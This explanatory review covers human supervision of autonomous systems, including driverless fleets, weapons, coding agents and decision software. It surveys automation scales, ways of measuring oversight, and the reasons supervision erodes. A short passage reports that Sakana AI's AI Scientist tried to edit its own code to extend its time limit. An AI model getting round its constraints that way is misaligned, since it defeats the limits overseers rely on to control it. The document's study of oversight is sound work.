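# Human supervision of autonomous systems: trends in civilian and military use

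## What human supervision means and how it is measured

Human supervision of an autonomous system means that people monitor a machine that acts largely by itself, and have the authority and practical ability to stop, correct or overrule it. Regulators often call this "oversight". Aircraft cockpits, power stations and air defence units have worked this way for decades. More recently, human supervision has spread to driverless taxis, software agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks), offices that decide on benefits or loans, and software that proposes targets in war.

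A company might test driverless vehicles with one employee in each, hands near the wheel, and a few years later have one employee in a control room supervise forty of them. It would be unclear whether supervision had got worse. The vehicles may need so little help that one attentive person is enough, or that person may be watching too many screens to notice most of what goes wrong. The same question arises when a missile crew stops aiming at single aircraft and starts managing a battery that aims itself. Answering it requires a clear idea of what supervisors do and a way to measure whether they do it.

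### From operator to supervisor

The engineer Thomas Sheridan wrote the standard description of the supervisor's job, which he called supervisory control. One or more people program a computer and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and motors. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence crews, traces the idea to space flight. A radio signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set the goals and the spacecraft handle the details.

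In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor works through two computers. The first displays the state of the process and accepts the supervisor's commands. It passes them to the second, which runs the vehicle, launcher or chemical plant. Most of what supervisors know about the process therefore comes from a screen.

Sheridan listed five tasks that remain for the person: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. When the person sees something odd on the display, they intervene and usually give the computer new instructions, and what they learn feeds into the next plan. Monitoring is only one of the five tasks, so an organisation can assign fewer people to it and more to teaching, for instance engineers who study recent failures and change the software.

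*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight applies to single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects one AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers look at behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, for example after noticing accuracy drift over several months. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. Counting the people in a control room measures only real-time oversight.

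Engineers have drawn up several scales for how much a machine does by itself. The best known, with ten levels, goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the version that Hawley and colleagues reprint, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, a short list or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes within a set time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 10 it ignores the operator. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for supervision, because an inattentive operator no longer keeps the machine from acting.

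However, a single number can't show how the level of automation varies across the parts of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an air defence radar can track aircraft without human help while a person still decides on every launch. They also argued that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it, and may leave them with new tasks.

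SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them to do so. A level 4 car operates within a defined area or set of conditions and must be able to reach a safe state without anyone's help. Level 5 removes the limits on area and conditions.

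*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its running example is an agent that helps produce a research report. An operator plans the work and does the browsing, while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and sources but cannot take over. An approver supplies passwords and signs off on consequential steps, and an observer gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The agent has the same model and tools in all five versions. The essay argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. If that is right, people need not supervise machines less just because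 the machines become more capable.

These scales describe how a system is designed, which can differ from how people use it. A car stays at level 2 whether its driver watches the road or a film. The one-dimensional scales also suggest a single path to full automation, along which people lose whatever control the machine gains. Critics have long objected to this view, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

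### In, on and out of the loop

Outside engineering, people mostly use cruder terms. A human is in the loop if the system cannot take an action until a person approves it, on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if no person can intervene in time. Usage varies somewhat. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, the on-the-loop supervisor oversees aggregate behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the term over the loop for people who set objectives and review overall performance. The bigger difficulty is that the terms are much less clear in awkward cases than they sound.

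An officer who must approve each target that a computer proposes is in the loop by definition, since nothing happens without the approval. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, cites reports of officers in an active conflict who gave this approval in as little as twenty seconds. They reportedly confirmed mainly a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person. Twenty seconds is hardly enough time to check more than that, so officers can refuse a target but will rarely find a reason to. How bad this is depends partly on what other people checked earlier, which the approval time alone does not show.

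The Patriot, a US Army missile system, is a hard case for "on the loop". Hawley and colleagues report that crews used it against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic, operator-monitored mode in both Gulf wars. Suppose, using invented figures, that the crew has ten seconds to object but needs fifteen to notice a problem, understand it and reach the control. Although formally on the loop, the operator is then effectively out of it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, recommends that when there is less time than a competent reviewer needs, designers set limits in advance on what the machine may do instead of putting the action in an approval queue.

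"Out of the loop" is also ambiguous. An observer, as the Knight Institute essay uses the term, can only read the agent's log and shut the agent down. Someone who reads the log each morning can stop a week-long literature review in good time, but if the agent deletes a customer database, the log entry appears only after the data is lost. Similarly, a benefits office might let software decide every claim and have staff check a sample afterwards. Nobody was in or on the loop for the claimant whose payment stopped last week, but staff who find a pattern of errors can have it fixed for next month's claimants.

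So the labels apply to a particular action at a particular moment, not to a whole system. One drone may have a person in the loop for firing but not for navigation.

### When supervision is effective

The officer with twenty seconds supervises nominally, meaning that the supervision exists only on paper. Effective supervision changes outcomes, because the person notices errors and can act on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes much the same distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm, and warns that much oversight in practice is a symbolic gesture.

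Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the main point of oversight is to reduce risk, and both the EDPS and Gaube and colleagues build on their argument. In this account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know about the risk and that action), self-control (they are able to go through with the action) and fitting intentions (they want to do so). A stop button that does not work removes causal power. Overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, which removes self-control.

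The first three conditions are also roughly those philosophers require before holding someone morally responsible. An organisation that withholds information or power from its overseers therefore has little justification for blaming them afterwards. Both the EDPS and Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats.

In practice, the conditions are information, understanding, time, authority and motive. Information has to reach the overseer while it is still useful, and Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant signals are spread across several systems or arrive late. Understanding is harder to supply. Explanations from the machine can help people grasp how it generally works, but the EDPS notes that they may not reveal when it is beyond its limits, and may give false confidence. They can therefore contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept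 a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong.

The time an operator needs depends on the question. In the EDPS's example, an operator can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. People who oversee a system may also lack authority over it. When the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, the external advisory group it set up had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

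Motive is the condition that organisations most easily overlook, since an overseer who is well informed and fully authorised may still share the wrong goal. The EDPS cites experiments that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

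The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a source and, in the case of the Dagstuhl framework, some authors. The conditions are supported more by argument than by measurement. Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. This is useful evidence that the template can help people think, but it doesn't show whether any harm was avoided.

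Debates about weapons have their own term, "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Liu and Xu (2025) observe in *Human-controllable AI* that the term still lacks an agreed definition.

### Five measures and what they miss

An organisation can claim to meet every condition, but declaring that oversight exists does not prove it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point and recommends reporting correction rates, review times and the reasons for rejections. Five measures cover most aspects of supervision.

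The supervision ratio is the number of machines, or of machine decisions, for each person on duty. It is easy to work out from the staff rota, but it doesn't measure how much attention each machine needs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for laboratories that hand research over to AI, distinguishes the demand for oversight from the capacity to provide it. Automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour, so the same staff can fall behind even if the number of machines per person stays the same. Better machines reduce the demand for oversight. The ratio also depends on who is counted, since the engineers who fix recurring faults seldom appear on a control-room rota.

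Another measure is the share of actions that a person approves in advance. It may be the most direct measure for an important class of actions, but more approvals do not always mean more supervision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human and one that refers five hundred. Turan argues that by the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's reviewer is clicking "Approve" out of habit.

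Turan then simulates this on 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity here, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions, the best share at that capacity, let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. No human reviewers took part, and the paper acknowledges that the result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. The simulation supports the argument that fewer approvals can mean better supervision, but it doesn't provide evidence about how quickly real people tire.

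The share of work that humans need to review also differs between systems, and a rate that is ample for one can be too low for another with nearly the same accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other needed 29.6%.

The intervention rate, or how often people step in per mile, hour, session or decision, is perhaps the most misread of the five. A falling rate may mean that the machine has improved or that the person has stopped paying attention. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, officers who override only its errors will have the same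 95% agreement rate as officers who override one case in twenty at random. But the officers who override at random will catch only one error in twenty, while the others will catch them all.

An override rate is hard to interpret without the machine's own error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its output. A high override rate is also weak evidence of good supervision, because people sometimes overrule machines that are right. For this reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* calls for reviews of individual cases alongside the figures.

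A very short time per decision can show that a review was not genuine, since nobody can read a forty-page file in eight seconds. Less extreme times are hard to interpret. An expert may need four seconds where a novice needs a minute, and a long time may mean that the reviewer was careful or was away from the desk. The measure also omits any work that someone else did earlier. Decision times are best compared with the time a competent person needs for that kind of case, which has to be established beforehand with reviewers who are not in a hurry.

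The share of errors caught is the closest measure of effective supervision, but it is also the hardest to obtain, since organisations seldom know about the errors that nobody caught. They can get around this by planting errors. In X-ray screening, Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threat items into the images at unpredictable moments and shows the screeners whether they spotted them. Programmers can seed faults in code in the same way. However, planted errors resemble only the errors that somebody thought of.

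Even a correct figure needs a companion, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's work with AI, borrows the remedy from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of wrong items that the reviewer corrects, and F the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

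where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The value d′ measures how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct output, and c measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before acting. Two reviewers may each catch 80% of errors. If one wrongly changes 5% of the good items, d′ is about 2.5; if the other wrongly changes 60% of them, d′ is about 0.6. The share of errors caught is identical, and the second reviewer is close to guessing.

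The best value of c depends on how often the machine is wrong. When errors are rare, most alarms are false, so a sensible reviewer requires stronger evidence. The paper gives a formula for the ideal threshold, which rises with the ratio of correct items to wrong ones and falls as missed errors become more serious. If misses and false alarms are equally serious, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who uses the ideal threshold catches about 64% of errors when the machine errs in one case in ten, but about 7% when it errs in one case in a thousand.

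The share of errors the reviewer catches has fallen from 64% to 7%, so by this measure supervision has collapsed. Yet the number of errors that get through has also fallen, from about 36 per thousand cases to fewer than one, and the reviewer has behaved rationally throughout. Continuing to catch 64% would be rational only if a miss mattered 111 times as much as a false alarm. That may well be true in aviation or targeting, where a drop to 7% would then be a real failure.

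All of this assumes that people agree on what counts as an error. Turan had a language model label the 125 agent actions as three different reviewers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These reviewers were simulated, but human reviewers would probably also disagree about actions such as installing a software package or rewriting a project's history.

### Ten operators, then ten times the vehicles

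A hypothetical fleet shows how far the measures can diverge. Ten operators serve 100 vehicles, and each vehicle requests help once an hour. The fleet later grows to 1,000 vehicles with the same number of operators, but each vehicle now requests help once every ten hours. The total stays at 100 requests an hour, so each operator still handles ten an hour. Assume that each vehicle makes 1,000 driving decisions an hour and waits for an answer whenever it requests help.

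| Measure | 100 vehicles | 1,000 vehicles | What would count as erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision ratio | 10 vehicles per operator | 100 vehicles per operator | Any rise, so the larger fleet fails at once |
| Share approved in advance | 1 decision in 1,000 | 1 decision in 10,000 | A fall in the share, above all for decisions that are as risky as before |
| Intervention rate | 1 per vehicle-hour, 10 per operator-hour | 0.1 per vehicle-hour, 10 per operator-hour | A fall larger than the improvement in the vehicles explains |
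| Time per decision | 6 minutes at most | 6 minutes at most | Less time than a competent person needs |
| Share of errors caught | Unknown | Unknown | A fall in d′, or a threshold too high for the cost of a miss |

Each operator now supervises ten times as many vehicles but spends as much time on each decision as before. The intervention rate can show either a tenfold drop in supervision or no change, depending on whether it is calculated per vehicle or per operator, and companies can choose which figure to publish.

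If the operators' whole job is to answer requests, the unchanged workload is the fairer description, and the company can reasonably say that it has expanded without weakening supervision. But a vehicle sends a request only when it detects a problem. The dangerous case is a vehicle that misinterprets a situation and carries on, because the operator then has to notice the error unprompted. If each request takes two minutes, every operator has forty minutes of each hour left for watching, which is four minutes per vehicle with ten vehicles and 24 seconds per vehicle with a hundred.

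Average workload also does not show how long vehicles wait when many need help at once. If a storm disrupts every vehicle at the same time, an operator in the smaller fleet clears the queue in twenty minutes, while the last vehicle in the larger fleet waits three hours and twenty minutes, even though both fleets have the same staff and average workload.

To learn how many silent mistakes its operators notice, the company would have to stage some at a known rate in both fleets, because none of its ordinary records would show this. It would then count how many the operators spotted, how long they took, and how often they stopped a vehicle that was doing nothing wrong.

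## Theories of why supervision shrinks or survives

On the simplest theory, supervision shrinks because human attention is scarce and better machines let each person supervise more of them. In the hypothetical fleet, the ten operators could take on ten times as many vehicles because each vehicle needed help a tenth as often. Other theories start from the cost of checking, the decay of skill, or pressure from competitors. These theories can all be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about where people will stay in charge.

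### Attention

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can run effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its user ignores it, and how much effort the user needs to get it going again. With both expressed as times,

machines per person = (time a machine runs unattended / time one intervention takes) + 1.

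If a machine runs for 10 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 30 seconds, one operator can supervise 21 machines, because there is time to attend to 20 others before the first needs help again. If engineers extend the run to 60 minutes, one operator can supervise 121. Each machine then gets about 30 seconds of attention an hour instead of nearly three minutes, even though nobody has decided to supervise it less.

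Both figures are upper limits. With 21 machines, the operator is busy every second, so no two machines can need help at once. If they do, one must wait, and because the schedule has no slack, every later machine is delayed too. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit alone reduces the maximum from 21 machines to 14, and from 121 to 84.

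Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time to the time each intervention takes. With an average wait of two minutes, the 21 machines become 5 and the 121 become 25. They measured waits in an experiment in which twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. Waits that arose because the operator had not noticed a problem, which the simple formula leaves out, averaged 264 seconds. Including the waits cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

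The usual reply is to pool the operators, so that any free person can answer any machine. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, use a formula from queueing theory for the share of requests that find nobody free:

P = (aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!),

where k is the number of supervisors on duty and a is the average number that the requests would keep busy if there were always someone free. Suppose the requests amount to 70% of the supervisors' time. A lone supervisor misses 41% of them, a pool of ten misses 8%, and a pool of a hundred misses about one in 7,000. A large fleet can therefore get quicker help than a small one with the same number of vehicles per person.

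Hickert and colleagues simulated one ordinary weekday of traffic at 1,097 motorway merges in three Californian counties. Supervising every merge in which a collision was possible took over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in each vehicle. The simulated vehicles needed help only with merging, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would be needed to supervise whole journeys.

Pooling also depends on requests arriving independently. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis encountered thousands of dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked a person to confirm, and the spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so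 operators might have had to free them in a particular order. A company could employ enough operators for such a day, but most would have little to do on ordinary days.

### Cost

Whether to pay those people is a question of cost. A check pays when

error probability × chance the checker catches the error × loss > cost of the check.

Suppose an error costs a company $1,000, a checker catches 60% of errors and each check costs $2. If the machine errs in 1% of its actions, a check prevents $6 of losses on average, so a company that minimises its costs will keep checking. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check prevents only $0.60 of losses, and the company will stop. The break-even point is one error in 300 actions.

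Suppose the company grows from 1,000 actions to 20,000 as its machine improves. At first it checks every action but misses 40% of the errors, for an expected loss of $4 per action, or $4,000 in total. Later it checks nothing, and the expected loss is $1 per action, or $20,000 in total. Each customer is safer, but the total expected loss is five times as large. Bringing back the checks would cost $40,000 and prevent $12,000 of losses, so the company has no financial reason to do it. *Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 paper on governing AI output, similarly suggests that AI could triple the applications to a review agency while halving the agency's error rate, in which case harmful approvals would rise by half.

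In the calculation, each of the 20,000 actions is a separate risk. If one software flaw can corrupt all of them at once, the loss used in the formula should be far larger than $1,000, and some form of checking may be worth its cost even when errors are very rare.

It also takes the error rate as known. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that a company can learn the rate only by checking. To be 95% confident that the machine errs less than once in 300 actions, the company must audit about 900 of them and find no errors. A machine with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass that test only about two times in five. Companies that stop earlier are relying on trust. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another AI. When told that the writer erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the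 nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved no people, though people face the same incentive.

Another response is to make checking cheaper. If software shows the reviewer exactly what changed and where each figure came from, and this cuts the cost of a check from $2 to $0.50, checking is worth the money again at an error rate of 0.1%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort or when they were more aware of the consequences of an error. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that, for regulated firms, a tool that extracts fields from documents can save money even if someone reviews everything, while a tool for judgement-heavy work may not, because checking a judgement costs nearly as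 much as making it.

Even a company that wants its AI's work checked may struggle to get reviewers to check it carefully. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises as the AI improves. Suppose a worker will check an item carefully only if doing so raises their expected pay by at least 10 cents, and the employer pays for each correct result. If 1% of the AI's results are wrong, careful checking raises the chance of being paid by at most one percentage point, so the payment must be at least $10 per correct result. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the payment must be at least $100.

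Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem, although some make the pay rise more slowly. Their solution is to pay a bonus for catching planted errors. If 2% of items contain a planted error, a $5 bonus is enough however good the machine becomes, and it costs an average of 10 cents per item. This works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary ones.

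### Skill

Both the fan-out formula and the cost model treat the supervisor's ability as fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge argued that automation wears this ability down. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the rest and take over in an emergency.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the plant, and people lose both when they don't use them. Operators are also called on when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have less. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm at a failing plant doesn't have that time.

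Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and better than people, the operator cannot check its decisions one by one in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

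The decline in supervisors' skills may take a generation to show. Bainbridge noted that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, with skills their successors would never acquire. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same reasoning to office work, arguing that companies that automate the tasks juniors learn from will later run short of people able to check the machines.

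Bainbridge recommended that operators practice, either by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person, may require the most training. Under the cost model, however, a company has the least reason to pay for supervisors when its machine rarely fails. The need for supervision also depends on whether the machine can simply stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight needs someone or something to keep flying it.

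Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to software agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who spends the day approving an agent's steps gets practice at approving but little at the work itself. They add that developers may create a feedback loop by treating approvals as evidence that the agent did well and using them in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

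Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan that the user must follow as it unfolds. This difference suggests that adaptation will be slower, but does not rule it out. Their evidence for lasting decline includes programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Measurements of skill loss among doctors are more direct evidence, but the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

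Proposed remedies include regular work without AI and rotation between tasks. Another is to plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The scheme of Yin and colleagues may avoid this by telling reviewers that the errors are planted.

### Competition

A company might know all this and still drop its checks because a rival has done so. If an agent finishes a task in 10 seconds, then waits 50 seconds for approval, a competitor that skips approval can complete six times as many tasks. The pressure to drop checks is stronger for weapons because the slower side may not survive.

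In a more general model by Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time, so the gap widens between what machines can do and what people can afford to check. Companies that deploy unchecked systems keep the gains and pass part of the risk to everyone else. If the company in the earlier example bears only $200 of each $1,000 loss, then at an error rate of 1% the $2 check is worth only $1.20 to the company. The company therefore drops the check, even though it is still worth $6 to society.

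The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that verification will keep taking a lot of human effort. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely adopted AI products produced output people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They doubt that AI can take over the checking, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. The speed gained by skipping review also matters less for long tasks. If an agent works for three hours and a person reviews the result in five minutes, a rival who skips the review saves less than 3% of the total time.

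### What keeps people in place

If a court holds the company liable for the full $1,000 instead of $200, the check is worth $6 to the company as well. Insurers have a similar reason to demand checks before they cover a system, and Catalini and colleagues expect them to sell guarantees of what AI agents do. However, the premium may cost a company less than the checks. Liability may also lead a company to keep a supervisor who does little supervising and serves mainly as a scapegoat. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

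Regulation can require a human check even when it is worth only $0.60. But requiring a person to be present is easier than requiring them to be attentive. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the frameworks require at each decision.

Customer demand can either sustain supervision or reduce it. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. But Passi and Singh note that companies market agents as seamless, and that an agent loses much of its value if the user has to review every action. A passenger may be glad that someone is watching a driverless taxi, while a programmer may pay for an agent because it interrupts less.

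An incident can lead a company to reduce human checks instead of restoring them. Waymo paused its service during the San Francisco power cut, then gave its vehicles more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company explained that the vehicles' requests for human confirmation dated from its early deployment and no longer suited its scale. Those requests had caused much of the trouble during the outage. A crash involving a vehicle that failed to ask for help could well lead a company to restore checks.

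### Supervision that moves

Waymo's change can also be seen as a different form of supervision, since engineers decided in advance how the vehicles should handle a situation that operators had been judging case by case. On this view, people supervise fewer individual actions but do more to design the system, set its limits and audit its results.

Passi and Singh describe steering, monitoring and auditing, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Steering means setting an agent's task, permissions and constraints before it starts. Monitoring takes place during the run, and auditing means reconstructing afterwards what the agent did. The laboratory's researchers wrote repeatable tasks, ran the agents under fixed conditions without watching them continuously, and then examined the outputs and logs. They sometimes found that an agent had reached a plausible result through a shortcut.

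Companies have a financial reason to move supervision in this way when their systems take many actions. If engineers spend $2,000 on a limit that blocks 30% of harmful errors, the limit costs $0.10 per action over 20,000 actions. At an error rate of 0.1%, it saves $0.30 per action, while the $2 check would cost more than it saves. The limit's cost per action falls further as the number of actions grows.

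However, limits work only if they are enforced. Passi and Singh describe Sakana AI's test of a system called the AI Scientist, which was supposed to keep its experiments within a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Limits also catch only the failures that somebody foresaw, and an audit cannot recover money that an agent has already sent to a fraudster. Passi and Singh consider steering, monitoring and auditing all necessary, so their account does not justify a company keeping only the cheapest of the three. A company that has dismissed its reviewers can claim that supervision has moved elsewhere, but the claim means little unless the company can show what supervisory work people now do.

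### What each theory predicts

A fall in the number of approvals per action would fit almost any of these theories. Telling them apart requires other records.

| Theory | What records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People take on more machines as each machine needs less help, and delays surge when many call at once | Staffing per machine stays the same although requests fall |
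| Cost | Checks disappear first where errors are cheap, and return when checking gets cheaper | Checks disappear equally fast for $10 and $10,000 errors |
| Skill | Overseers catch fewer errors after years of automated work, with the same staffing and time per case | Those who never practise by hand do as well in surprise tests as those who do |
| Competition | Checks go fastest where rivals are close, waiting is costly and outsiders bear the losses | Organisations without rivals drop checks just as fast |
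| Relocation | Approvals fall while work on limits, testing and audits grows, and serious errors do not increase | Approvals fall and no other supervision grows |

Reduced effort and lost skill are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict that reviewers will miss more errors as machines improve. An employer could test for them by planting errors and, for one week, offering a large bonus for finding them. If the reviewers' catch rate recovers at once, they had been saving effort. If it stays low even though they spend longer on each case, they have probably lost the ability to find the errors, and higher pay will not quickly restore it.

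## Experiments on how well people catch machine errors

Experimenters know how many machine errors people missed because they inserted the errors themselves. Most organisations lack this count, so experiments are the best evidence on when supervisors fail, although volunteers in a short session have much less at stake than a pilot or a missile crew.

### Watching for rare failures

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and report its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 25% in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is the basis for the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited.

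Mackworth's participants had only one task, but most supervisors have several. This leads to a different problem, complacency, in which supervisors check the machine too rarely because other tasks compete for their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on this problem and found complacency among experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome it.

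Rare failures make complacency worse. Someone who has checked a display a hundred times and found no errors has good reason to expect none the next time, and to look at something else. An expert has usually seen the machine work correctly more often than a novice, so experience can strengthen that expectation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that fits this account. People made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

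Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. They also concluded that it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer is not a complete safeguard.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an operator overlooks a driverless taxi heading into a flooded street. It also leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, as when an officer accepts a computer's misidentification of an aircraft. The recent experiments on hiring and targeting test errors of commission, so they are weaker evidence about how well people catch errors by machines that act without human approval.

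### When people overrule the machine

A supervisor can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. Researchers account for both kinds of mistake by comparing the results of a person and a machine working together with the results of each alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

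In two tasks from one study in the pool, the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors it made in every 100 cases. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They would have done better to accept all its answers, because they replaced at least four correct answers with wrong ones in every 100 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

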